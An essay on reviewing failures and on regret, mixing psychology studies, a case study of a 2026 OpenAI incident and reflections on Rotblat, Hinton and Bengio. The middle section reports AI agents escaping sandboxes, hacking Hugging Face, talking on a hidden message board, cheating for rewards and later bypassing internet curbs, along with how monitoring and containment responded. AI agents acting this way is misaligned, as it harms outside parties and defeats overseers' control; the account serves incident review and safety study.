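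Reviewing successes is useful too. *After-Event Reviews* (Ellis and Davidi, 2005) studied Israeli soldiers doing a series of navigation exercises. Those who discussed both their successes and their failures improved more than those who discussed only their failures.

These studies mostly involve tasks that people soon repeat, with results that are easy to measure. The participants have little reason to hide anything. A company reviewing a serious accident may face lawsuits and may never see the same accident again. The studies are good evidence that the method can work, but their averages do not predict how much such a company would gain.

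### Thinking about how, and thinking about why me

Looking back can also be *rumination*, or going over one's distress and its possible causes again and again. In *Effects of Self-Focused Rumination on Negative Thinking and Interpersonal Problem Solving* (Lyubomirsky and Nolen-Hoeksema, 1995), students spent eight minutes thinking either about their feelings and what these might mean, or about neutral things such as clouds forming in the sky. They then suggested solutions to everyday problems with other people.

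Among students in a low mood, those who had thought about their feelings offered worse solutions than those who had thought about neutral things. Thinking about feelings did not have this effect on students in a normal mood. People who have just failed at something important are often in a low mood, so they may be the most susceptible. But the experiment compared thinking about feelings with a distraction, so it does not show that people should avoid thinking about the failure itself.

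The British psychologist Edward Watkins studied how the form of such thinking affects problem solving and mood. In *Distinct Modes of Ruminative Self-Focus* (2005), Watkins and Moulds had people with depression think about themselves either abstractly, in terms of causes and meanings, or concretely, in terms of what they were experiencing. They solved problems better after thinking concretely. In *Processing Mode Causally Influences Emotional Reactivity* (2008), Watkins, Moberly and Moulds trained people either to ask why events happened and what they meant, or to picture how they unfolded. Everyone then took a test designed to make them fail, and mood fell further among those trained to ask why.

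The army's third question is also a "why" question, but it is about a particular event. Someone can act on the answer to "Why did nobody carry a spare battery?", whereas "Why do I always let people down?" calls for a judgment of a whole person that no single fact can settle. A reviewer can usually turn the second kind of question into the first by asking what happened just before things went wrong.

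People can also explain a failure away. In The Harvard Gazette's *‘Harvard Thinking’: Breaking the regret cycle*, the neuroscientist Elizabeth Phelps describes how people reinterpret what they did until they feel better about it, and the psychiatrist Susan Block warns that they then learn nothing from it.

### Regret that comes too early

Regret can mislead people even when they think about a specific choice. In *Learning From ‘What Might Have Been’*, Petrova, Gross and Gerstenberg had 176 people play a five-minute game in which they picked fruit 60 times, each time from one of three trees. The players weren't told that the trees gave ripe fruit 70, 50 and 20 per cent of the time, and they never saw what the trees they passed over would have given. One group rated its regret after each rotten fruit in the first 30 picks, and another did so in the last 30. A control group never rated its regret.

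The researchers scored each player by adding up the chances of ripe fruit on the trees they chose. Always picking the best tree would score 42, and picking at random would average 28. Players who rated their regret early scored 1.62 points lower than the control group, about an eighth of the gap between random and perfect play. The researchers had expected players who rated it late to beat the control group, but those players did no better and may have done slightly worse.

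They use one of their models to explain how regret could do this. A player starts by giving every tree a 50 per cent chance of bearing ripe fruit. After one rotten fruit, a careful learner lowers the estimate for that tree to 33 per cent and leaves the others at 50 per cent. A regretful learner also imagines that the other trees would have given ripe fruit. If imagined fruit counts half as much as real fruit, the estimate for each of the other trees rises to 60 per cent, although the player has learnt nothing about them. Such a player may abandon the best tree after one piece of bad luck. This over-correction does most harm early on, when the player has few real results to weigh against the imagined ones.

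The evidence for the effect of timing is weaker than the evidence that early regret did harm. The plausible ranges for the two regret groups overlap a good deal, so the late group may have suffered almost as much. Answering a question after every failure may also have been distracting in itself.

### A repair in early July

In 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had to review a serious failure while under pressure to continue. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that OpenAI and its rival Anthropic were preparing for expected stock market listings, and that differences over safety could put them on different release timetables.

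The failure involved AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by themselves with tools such as web searches and code. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could find and exploit security flaws. It meant to keep them off the internet and ran them in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. In July the agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Nearly 700 agents took part, according to the news agency AFP. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they ran code on dozens of the platform's servers and obtained some private data, although nobody had told them to.

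OpenAI had already received several warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a shared system as a message board and other agents reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that staff on duty traced the activity to the message board and decided not to stop the test.

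On 4 July the agents' activity brought the shared system down. The security team closed a known weakness, removed exposed passwords, rebuilt the system and let the tests resume. By 8 July the agents had set up a new message board, and on 11 July they began the break-in. OpenAI did not link the break-in to its agents until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced the attack.

The early July repair was a kind of review, but it stopped too soon. The team found and fixed what had broken but did not establish why agents that were supposed to work alone were exchanging messages. According to OpenAI, the leaders of the response did not know about the message board or how much it mattered. An after-action review might have helped by including the people who had seen the agents' behaviour in May, giving the leaders more than one source of information.

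Hindsight makes these signs look clearer than they were. A single odd message in May would have been easy to dismiss, but restarting in July, after an alert and an outage, is harder to excuse. OpenAI wrote in its technical report, as quoted by Axios, that early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, but in a blog post the same day it wrote that they "should have".

### Who reviewed what

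OpenAI then paused some training for two weeks, as it announced on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run of this kind remained on hold. OpenAI had a second reason for caution, which was that it thought Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached a critical level of hacking ability.

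On 26 August OpenAI published its technical report, and METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, published their own. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives their lengths as 37 and 91 pages.

OpenAI identified four patterns in the agents' behaviour: cheating to get rewards, continuing to try when a task seemed impossible, communicating without permission and adopting one another's goals. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. These made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that earlier training had sometimes rewarded agents for cheating.

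These findings are concrete enough to act on. If agents cause problems when they are stuck, for example, a developer can reward them for reporting that a task is impossible.

OpenAI also found that these tests lacked several of the protections in its public products. It estimated that its current monitoring system, in which other AI models check an agent's written reasoning and actions, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. But for its investigation OpenAI had improved its monitoring specifically to catch the kinds of behaviour seen in July, so this incident would be easier to detect than a new one.

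The outside review produced a long report, but its scope was narrow. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They say they examined the period from 26 June to 13 July, but Fortune reports that OpenAI asked for an analysis of only 7 to 13 July. Both periods exclude the warning in May and the week OpenAI discovered the break-in. The investigators studied the agents more than the company's decisions. They stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it.

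A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of the review, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, objected to OpenAI's restrictive terms and called for the kind of access that American transport accident investigators have. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR itself wants deeper investigations, in which outsiders would examine whether particular training runs caused the behaviour and whether the planned remedies would work. These could take weeks or months. Security specialists in IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) thought OpenAI's report left open what standards and controls the industry should adopt.

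The division of work matters because a company's own staff know its systems best but also have reasons to protect it. In the army's formal reviews, observers watch the whole exercise. In OpenAI's case, the outsiders saw only part of the failure, and the company was the main judge of its own response. It was still reviewing that response when it published its findings.

### The restart and the incident of 20 September

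Among other changes, OpenAI strengthened the barriers around its training systems and extended monitoring to all training and testing in which its more capable models used tools. It also wrote clearer rules about who could stop a run or approve a restart. After the most serious alerts, it expected staff to pause the activity unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

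OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Some may therefore have come from its concerns about Astra rather than from reviewing the break-in.

On 28 August, two days after publishing its report, OpenAI restarted its largest run. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that it did so once new safety and security requirements were in place. The company also described a test based on the July incident, in which models faced the hardest tasks and had a chance to attack the systems around them. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, attempted an attack in 56 per cent of tests when it ran without its usual safeguards, while Astra never attempted one. This is encouraging evidence about that behaviour, but a test modelled on the last failure may miss a different kind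 of failure.

On 16 September OpenAI also disclosed six earlier incidents. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* describes one from October 2025, in which a model put a file online so that it could cite the file in a test answer. In April 2026, an agent shared files with other agents over the public internet, although their task was to use only local files. Both cheating and unauthorised communication had therefore occurred before the first message appeared in May. OpenAI could have learnt more from the July break-in by examining it together with these earlier cases.

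Four days later, another agent got around the restrictions on its internet access while looking for information about a person. After its search tool returned unhelpful results, it found a gap in the company's network controls and sent questions to an outside chatbot, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The run did not stop automatically as it should have, and staff were unsure whether it was supposed to. They stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert.

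OpenAI then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that the pause came hours after the company announced on 25 September that it was reviewing several other incidents, from the summer, in which agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching government websites. In its own report, OpenAI attributed the pause to the escape on 20 September.

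### Whether the first review failed

If the August review was meant to stop agents from ever reaching the internet again, it failed in less than four weeks. But one failure is weak evidence about the review as a whole. Comparing what OpenAI learnt or changed with what happened next is more informative.

| After the July break-in | On 20 September |
|---|---|
| OpenAI found that agents stuck on a task looked for answers elsewhere | An agent stuck on a task did so again |
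| It strengthened the barriers to the internet | A gap remained |
| It extended monitoring to more training and testing | Monitoring raised an alert |
| It set a 30-minute limit for responding to the most serious alerts | Staff took about two and a half hours to stop the run |

Monitoring seems to have improved. In July the agents attacked another company for days before OpenAI knew, while in September OpenAI's systems flagged the behaviour and staff ended the run. The known harm was also far smaller in September, when a single agent sent some questions to a chatbot.

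The new training may still have helped, despite the agent's behaviour. Business Standard quotes OpenAI as saying that its reward system "already correctly penalised this behaviour". A model in training is still learning from its penalties, so a developer should expect some bad behaviour and rely on the barriers to contain it. The gap left in those barriers is therefore more worrying than the agent's attempt to find one.

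The slow response is the clearest sign that the first review had not worked. In August, OpenAI had already identified poor escalation as a cause and promised clearer rules about stopping. Its published account does not show whether the 30-minute limit covered the September alert. Even if it did not, the staff's confusion suggests that OpenAI had rewritten the procedure without practising it enough. Soldiers test the answer to their fourth question in the next exercise, and OpenAI could have tested its new procedure with false alarms.

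The September incident is also poor evidence about whether OpenAI should have waited longer before restarting on 28 August, because a longer pause helps only if people use it to look for the right weaknesses.

### Writing down the argument for safety

On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued more generally that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on the most advanced models. Ideally these would be *safety cases*, organised, evidence-based arguments about risk like those engineers use in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI said this was an aim and that it could not yet match the standard of those industries.

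A safety case, like any written forecast, makes a later review easier. OpenAI's safety case for the September run assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any successful attempt. When the agent reached the internet, reviewers could see at once that the first assumption was false.

The same example shows why a written argument also needs someone to check its assumptions before the run begins, preferably someone in no hurry to start it. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the proposed guidelines include repeated attempts to break the company's own defences, and records of agents' activity that nobody can alter. The guidelines apply only to this stage of training, not to how OpenAI's staff or customers later use a model.

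OpenAI has also held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which the company published on 18 November 2026, gives Astra as an example of a model that OpenAI holds back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* counts the 11 days from the incident on 20 September. If the wider pause began on 25 September, as Condon's report implies, it lasted six days.

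Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems. They succeeded, finding unknown software flaws and faulty settings that let them reach the live internet. The company said it had repaired these weaknesses and had found no route that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors. This test prepares for a restart better than re-creating the July incident as a test would, because the agents can find failures that nobody has thought of.

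It also suggests that OpenAI's decision to cut training off from the live internet was not an over-correction. By October, OpenAI had evidence from two real escapes and several more in its own tests, far more than a player has who abandons a tree after one rotten fruit.

Outside confirmation is still incomplete. METR and Redwood announced on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told the two groups that it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. By then, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

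In its November post, OpenAI described a safety review at each stage, from training through internal use to public release. The company would rely most on isolation and monitoring during training, when it is least sure how a model will behave.

### Fix the lab or close it

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told Ezra Klein of the New York Times that if developers really had no way to stop models from escaping during tests and damaging the world, "we have to shut the labs down" (TechSpot, *Jensen Huang says AI labs that can't control their systems should shut*, 2026). He was not calling for OpenAI to close at once, and he has dismissed claims that AI could destroy the world by 2030.

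His wider argument is that companies can already choose not to release unsafe products, so governments should apply existing laws instead of writing new ones. Nvidia has an interest in this, since it sells chips to the laboratories and now owns Hugging Face. That does not make the argument wrong, but it does not cover part of the July incident. The agents escaped during a test, so withholding the model from release would not have protected anyone.

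His condition for closure covers testing but is hard to apply. OpenAI can answer that it found the weaknesses, repaired them and improved its monitoring, so containment is difficult but not impossible. A critic can reply that OpenAI also thought it had repaired its systems in early July, and again in August. One of the outside investigators wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the attack was a major warning shot and "might be the last one we get".

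A more practical rule would be to stop until there is good evidence that the next run can be contained. OpenAI's proposal for safety cases comes close to this, and Huang could accept it without supporting new laws. They would then disagree with outside critics about who decides when the evidence is good enough. In OpenAI's November account, its own teams make that decision. An internal advisory group may review it, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee it.

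## Scientists who came to regret their work: Rotblat, Hinton and Bengio

Scientists who come to doubt the purpose of their work face a harder choice than a company that finds a gap in its defences. The company can repair the gap and carry on, but the scientists' work may do the most harm if it succeeds. The scientists must also decide how to view the years they have already given to it, and whether those years should affect what they do next.

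### Why Joseph Rotblat left the bomb project

In 1939 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat worked out that an atomic bomb might be possible. Secular Solstice's *Joseph Rotblat on the Development of Nuclear Weapons*, a script that uses his own words, describes how he showed his calculations to Ludwik Wertenstein, his former supervisor in Poland. Wertenstein found nothing wrong with the science and would never do such work himself, but he left the decision to Rotblat's conscience. Rotblat went back to his job in Liverpool, and war broke out two days later. Germany overran Poland within weeks, which overcame Rotblat's scruples.

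In *Leaving the bomb project*, Rotblat (1985) explained that he had persuaded himself that the Allies could stop Germany from using an atomic bomb only if they could retaliate. He never meant anyone to use the Allied bomb. By 1985 he thought this reasoning was foolish. The blog post *leaving manhatten project* (Miller, 2005) quotes him as writing that Hitler's last order would probably have been to destroy London, however terrible the retribution.

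In early 1944 he joined the Manhattan Project, the American-led programme to build the bomb, at its Los Alamos laboratory. *Rotblat Account*, a long extract from his essay, published on an American nuclear museum's website, describes his time there. In March, General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, remarked over dinner that the project's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, who were then allies. The physicist Niels Bohr told Rotblat that he feared an arms race. The work was also going slowly, and if the Americans needed this long, Germany was unlikely to finish first.

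Rotblat stayed for several more months because he could not rule out the Germans finding a shortcut, as he recalls in the biography *Joseph Rotblat*. Towards the end of 1944 he learned that Germany had abandoned its project. He asked to leave and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

Rotblat asked whether his reason for starting still held. He had joined only because Germany might build a bomb, so once that threat was gone, he had no reason to stay. Many of his colleagues had joined for the same reason but stayed, and he gives several explanations. The most common was that they were curious whether the bomb would work and wanted to see the test before joining any debate about its use. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some agreed with Rotblat but feared for their careers. He writes that the majority had no moral scruples and left it to others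 to decide how to use their work.

When the original reason for a project disappears, its members should reconsider, but they may find another good reason to continue. A physicist could consistently stay at Los Alamos if he came to believe that the bomb would shorten the war with Japan. The danger is that people adopt a new reason because they are already on the project. In an interview held by the National Security Archive, Rotblat describes how the thinking at Los Alamos gradually moved from deterring Germany to using the bomb to finish the war quickly. A physicist could have checked himself by asking whether he would originally have joined to build a bomb for use on Japan. If not, he needed to be able to explain what had changed.

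The plan to wait for the test left only three weeks to influence the decision. The test took place on 16 July 1945, and the bomb fell on Hiroshima on 6 August.

Rotblat's departure could not influence it either. Security officers had accused him of planning to give the bomb's secrets to the Soviets. He showed that the evidence was false, but their chief still forbade him to discuss his reasons for leaving. The official story was that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland. According to Holdren's *Retrospective*, Rotblat's obituary in *Science*, he was the only scientist who left the project on moral grounds.

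His essay also recalls events from forty years earlier. *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (Underwood, 2013) reports that some of Rotblat's own papers are inconsistent with parts of his account. Anyone using his story should be cautious about details that rest only on his word, such as exactly what Groves said, though the inconsistencies do not show that he lied.

Back in Britain, Rotblat moved into medical physics because he wanted to decide for himself how people would apply his research. He helped found the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists discuss how to reduce the danger from nuclear weapons, and shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with the organization. Even so, he wrote that he could not guarantee he would behave differently in a similar situation, and he concluded that preventing such situations mattered most.

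### Hinton's two kinds of regret

Geoffrey Hinton has worked since the 1970s on neural networks, computer programs that learn from examples by adjusting the connections between many simple units. Today's language models are built this way. In 2023 he announced that he was leaving Google, and Dagsavisen's *«Gudfaren» av kunstig intelligens slutter i Google* (2023) reported that he had told the New York Times he regretted his work. The Daily Beast's *‘Godfather of AI’ Who Regretted His Life’s Work Wins Nobel Prize* quotes him as saying he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done it if he had not.

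He has since given a different answer. Shortly before he collected his Nobel Prize in December 2024, he said he had no "guilty regret", which he defined as regret for doing something you knew at the time you should not do. According to CKPG Today's *Nobel recipient Geoffrey Hinton wishes he thoughts of AI safety sooner* (2024), he would do the same again in the same circumstances, but he wished he had thought about safety earlier. A year later, in an interview with Sun (2025), he distinguished guilty regret from regret in hindsight. He said he did not feel guilty because he had expected AI to be mainly good and was not very aware of the risks.

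Hinton judges his decisions ex ante rather than ex post, by asking whether he would choose the same way with the same knowledge. But that test leaves out what he could have found out. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that people might lose control of machines whose purposes they had specified badly, and I. J. Good wrote in 1965 about machines that would design better machines. Neither gave a researcher in the 1980s much reason to fear neural networks, which could then do very little. Ignorance is a weaker excuse for Hinton's last years at Google, when the networks were improving quickly and other researchers were already studying the risks. He seems to accept this, since he wishes he had thought about safety earlier. He can regret that omission without thinking that he should have stayed out of AI.

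In January 2026 Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that it made him "very sad" to have put his life into something that was now extremely dangerous while people were not taking the dangers seriously enough. The Indian Express's *‘They will wipe us out’* is headlined as regret for his life's work, but the article reports that he does not regret his role. He said others would have developed AI without him. According to Newsbomb's *Ο «νονός της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης» αποκαλύπτει ότι φοβάται αυτό που δημιούργησε*, he also said he would not undo his work.

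In October 2026 he told the Guardian that "it might be that we would have been better off never developing it". The Tom's Guide headline, *'We would have been better off never developing it'*, leaves out "it might be". His October statement is compatible with the one he made in January. He can think that the world might be better off without AI and still see no point in undoing his own work if others would have developed AI anyway.

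He also explained why he does not want to wait and see. If AI takes over, he said, "you don't get a second chance", as Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a ‘Corrupt, Senile Felon’* reports. People usually learn from regret after something has gone wrong, but with a disaster on this scale they would have to act on what they expect to regret.

### Bengio, Hassabis and a resignation

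Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks. In May 2023 he told the BBC that he felt "lost" over his life's work. He said he would have put safety ahead of usefulness if he had realised how fast AI would develop. He also said he had to keep discussing it with others.

That August he published an essay, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, about how hard it is for researchers to accept that their work might be harmful, since they want to feel good about it. He had come across the arguments about risk years earlier but had not taken them seriously enough. A researcher in this position has reason to distrust both his past and his present judgment, because he still wants to feel good about the work even after he notices that wish.

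Bengio stayed in the field but changed what he works on. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a non-profit that is trying to build what he calls a "Scientist AI". This system would explain and predict things without having goals of its own, and could estimate whether another AI's proposed action was dangerous. In January 2026 he told Fortune that this work had made him much more optimistic about finding a technical solution, a clear change from feeling lost. He is judging his own project, so outsiders should wait for independent tests before sharing his optimism.

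Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has a narrower regret. He wishes that companies had released AI later, not that nobody had developed it. He told the Guardian in August 2025 that if he had had his way, AI would have stayed in the laboratory for longer while researchers did more work like AlphaFold, his company's system for predicting protein shapes. His wording suggests that he does not think the decision was his.

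Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and warned that AI could kill all humans. When *Newsnight* asked Hinton about the prediction on 9 September, he agreed that a 10 per cent chance did not seem unreasonable, according to The Poke's *Victoria Derbyshire’s eye-opening response to the threat posed by AI to humanity* (2026). NDTV reported that Coxon left before he fully owned his shares in the company. Some of Rotblat's colleagues had stayed to protect their careers. Giving up money is evidence that Coxon was sincere, but not that he was right. His resignation, like Rotblat's, was mainly a decision about what he would help to build next.

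### The lorry driver

Bernard Williams used the term agent-regret for what people feel about harm they have caused. His example is a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Other people will rightly try to comfort him by telling him he could not have helped it. But they would think something was wrong with him if he accepted this at once and felt no worse than a bystander. He may also want to do something for the family, even though he has no fault to compensate them for.

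On this view, Hinton can be free of guilt and still feel something a bystander cannot, because he is sad that he put his own life into AI. But the child in Williams's example is already dead, whereas the disaster Hinton fears may never happen. For now his feeling is partly dread, and he can still help to prevent the disaster.

Rotblat's case is closer to the lorry driver's, although Rotblat left Los Alamos before anyone tested a bomb. His experiments in Liverpool had helped to show that a bomb was feasible, and leaving did not undo that contribution. He could fittingly feel agent-regret about Hiroshima, even if he had been right both to start the work and to stop.

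Wojtowicz argues in *The Purity of Agent-Regret* that people can feel agent-regret without regretting the result of their action, because their feelings about something can depend on whether they were involved in it. On the usual account, they regret the action because they wish the result had not happened. But a physicist at Los Alamos might believe that the bombs saved more lives than they took, and not wish them undone, and still be pained that he helped make them. If Wojtowicz is right, we cannot conclude from a scientist's pain that he thinks his work made the world worse.

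Agent-regret can lead people to repair what they have done, but it is not the only reason to do so. iefimerida's *«Ίσως τελικά η ανθρωπότητα να ήταν καλύτερα χωρίς την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη»* reports that Hinton feels a duty to speak out because his reputation has made him a spokesman for the field, and that he must risk all of that reputation. This duty depends more on what he can do now than on what he caused, so an equally famous scientist who had never worked on neural networks would have much the same duty.

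### Is regret only a second pain?

Some philosophers think that people would be better off without any of these feelings. In his *Ethics* (1677), Spinoza wrote that someone who repents of an action is doubly wretched. The German philosopher Rüdiger Bittner developed the idea in an article that asks whether regret is ever reasonable, *Is It Reasonable to Regret Things One Did?* (1992). The argument runs roughly as follows:

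1. Someone who has done something bad has already suffered or caused one evil.
2. Regret is painful, so it adds another.
3. The person can admit the act, repair the harm and behave better in future without this pain.

It is not reasonable to regret what one has done. In *The Normative Justifications of Regret*, Briley (2019) counts Bittner among several scholars who see little practical or moral justification for regret.

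The third premise is the most doubtful. Spinoza admitted that repentance usually does more good than harm, because people seldom live by reason. A perfectly reasonable physicist might change his career after calmly reviewing the evidence. Rotblat called his work on the bomb traumatic and said the effect had lasted all his life. We can't know whether he would have campaigned against nuclear weapons for decades without that trauma.

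Critics also say that the pain is part of caring about what happened. If a widow felt nothing when her husband died, we would doubt that she had loved him. Similarly, an engineer who agrees that his bridge killed ten people and pays the families, but feels nothing, seems not to have fully grasped what he is admitting. Bittner can reply that this is only a habit of judging people by their feelings, and that the families need the money and a safe bridge. But the families may also want to know that the engineer will take more care next time, and his distress is some evidence that he will.

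A related objection is that people who never regret anything lose touch with part of themselves. Bittner answers that they can admit what they did and still regard it as history. Rotblat's career shows why that answer may be inadequate. He knew about the hydrogen bomb from Los Alamos, so treating his time there as finished would have meant ignoring knowledge that was useful to his later work. But he could have used that knowledge without feeling any pain, so his example supports remembering the past more than it supports regretting it.

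Hinton's case best supports Bittner's view. He says he feels no guilty regret, yet he warns people more persistently than most of those who do. Bengio's "lost" feeling supports the critics less than it might seem to, because the experiments on rumination suggest that a person can also get stuck in such a feeling. Soon having a specific problem to work on is probably what helped him.

Peijnenburg argues in *Is What Is Done Done?* (2005) that people can partly fulfil the wish that they had not done something. An action expresses a tendency, and we identify a tendency from many actions, including later ones. A man who snaps at a colleague once and is patient for the next ten years turns out not to have been a bully. On this view, Rotblat's later life affects whether joining the bomb project was typical of him, but not what the bomb did to Hiroshima. Someone who hopes to change what a past action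 shows about their character has a reason to act well now, but has to accept that the action's victims may not care.

### Attachments that depend on a mistake

In *The View from Here* (2013), the American philosopher R. Jay Wallace asks whether people can fully regret something that made their present life possible. He discusses a case from Derek Parfit in which a 14-year-old girl decides to have a child. She has good reason to wait, because she is too young to give a child a good start. Years later she loves her son, who would never have existed if she had waited, so she can't sincerely wish, all things considered, that she had decided differently.

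Wallace thinks her decision was a mistake when she made it and remains one. He claims that to love someone or value a project is to be glad that they exist, which commits people to affirming whatever was necessary for them to exist. So a person can have made a mistake that they can no longer regret on balance. In Williams's view of Gauguin, by contrast, success can justify the decision. In an interview for Philosophy Talk's *The Logic of Regret*, Wallace said that neither people untroubled by their past nor people who constantly second-guess it seem to have the right attitude.

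The argument may prove too much. Almost everybody born in Europe since 1945 owes their existence to the Second World War, because without it their parents or grandparents would have met other people or had children at other times. If loving your daughter commits you to affirming everything her existence depended on, you have to affirm the war. Wallace accepts conclusions like this and finds them disturbing. Many readers will think instead that you can be glad your daughter exists and still wish, on balance, that the war had not happened, even knowing that she would not exist without it.

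In less extreme cases, people can often separate what they value from what they regret. They can admire the rescuers after an earthquake and still wish there had been no earthquake. A doctor who loves her work on malaria would not be sorry if malaria had never existed. Similarly, Rotblat could value Pugwash and still wish nuclear weapons had never existed. He valued it because it might help to get rid of them, so a world without them would have given him what he wanted from it.

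Hinton and Bengio can't so easily separate what they value in their careers from what worries them. Their friendships, their students and years of discovery, which they value for their own sake, all came from the research they now worry about. Hinton also looks forward to the benefits of AI in medicine and education. If Wallace is right, we should expect such scientists to find it very hard to regret their careers as a whole, whatever the evidence about AI. Hinton's statement that he would not undo his work is therefore weak evidence that the work was good for the world. His October remark deserves more attention because it goes against his attachments.

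Hassabis may have the least trouble. He can regret an early release while still standing by the research, because his laboratory made AlphaFold before the public started using chatbots.

### "Somebody else would have"

Hinton's "normal excuse" from 2023 is a claim about how much difference his work made, which depends on what would have happened without him. He made no difference if someone else would have made the same discoveries on the same day, but even a field full of talented people rarely replaces a scientist that quickly. More likely, the same technology would have arrived a little later.

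Suppose a technology does 120 units of harm a year, and one scientist's work brings it forward by a month. Her work has added 10 units of harm, much less than the technology's total.

Even a short delay matters when a catastrophe can happen only once, because it gives people more time to prepare. Suppose AI has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone, and another year of preparation would reduce this to 9 per cent. If every week of that year helps equally, bringing AI forward by one week raises the risk by about 0.02 percentage points. With eight billion people alive, that means about 1.5 million extra deaths on average. The figures are invented, but they show how a scientist who sped AI up by only a week could still do great harm. A week's delay would also postpone any medical benefits, so whether the scientist did harm overall depends on both effects.

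The excuse that someone else would have done the work is less convincing as a denial of responsibility. Suppose two assassins follow the same man, and the second will shoot if the first does not. If the first shoots, he has committed murder, even though the man would have died anyway. If being replaceable removed responsibility, neither assassin would be to blame, because each could point to the other.

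Williams gave a more difficult example in 1973. George is a chemist who needs work and objects to chemical weapons. He hears of a job in a laboratory that develops them, and if he turns it down, a more enthusiastic chemist will take it and get faster results. Someone who counts only consequences will tell George to accept. Williams did not think the choice was that simple, because George would spend his days on work he deeply opposes, and the other chemist's actions would not be George's own. But if George refuses, he should not tell himself that he made the world safer, because the weapons will be developed sooner.

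A third example concerns harm done by many people together. In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), the philosopher Jonathan Glover imagines a village where 100 people each have a bowl of 100 beans. A hundred bandits raid it, and each takes one bowl. The bandits feel guilty, so the next time each takes one bean from every bowl. No villager can notice the loss of one bean, but the villagers go hungry just as they did after the first raid. If thousands of researchers each speed up a dangerous technology by a day or less, each can truthfully say that their part was tiny, but that doesn't mean nobody is responsible for the result.

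Hinton has a better defence than this excuse. He says he expected his early work to do good, whereas the assassins and bandits know they are doing harm. He has given this answer since 2024, and it deals with blame more directly. Researchers who join the field now can't use it in the same way, because they have heard the warnings, including his. They have to show that their work reduces the risk or that its benefits are worth the risk.

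Replaceability also affects the choice to leave. Rotblat's departure had no known effect on the date of the first bomb. If a large company can replace one researcher within weeks, Coxon's absence may not slow it down either. Either man could still refuse to take part for George's reasons. Someone who leaves may also do more by speaking publicly than by stopping work. Coxon was able to speak publicly, which security officers prevented Rotblat from doing in 1944.

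### Estimating one researcher's difference

A few researchers have tried to quantify their own contribution. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI from 2017 until early 2021 on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to give answers that people rate highly. Christiano saw it as a first step towards making powerful AI do what people want. But it also made language models more useful, and OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (Christiano, 2023), he asked whether the work had done more harm than good.

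He argued that the work had been valuable because researchers find it hard to study more difficult safety problems until somebody has solved the basic ones, and because several more ambitious safety methods use the same techniques. As for the harm, he thought others would have developed RLHF once it mattered commercially, and that simpler methods worked almost as well. He made a "wild" guess that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a per cent during those years, and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3 per cent of four years is a little over four days.

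Oliver Habryka, who runs the LessWrong forum where the post appeared, thought this was far too low. He pointed to ChatGPT, which had reached about 100 million monthly users within two months of its release. He estimated that ChatGPT's success was equivalent to an extra $10 billion of investment in AI, and thought RLHF accounted for at least half of ChatGPT's impact.

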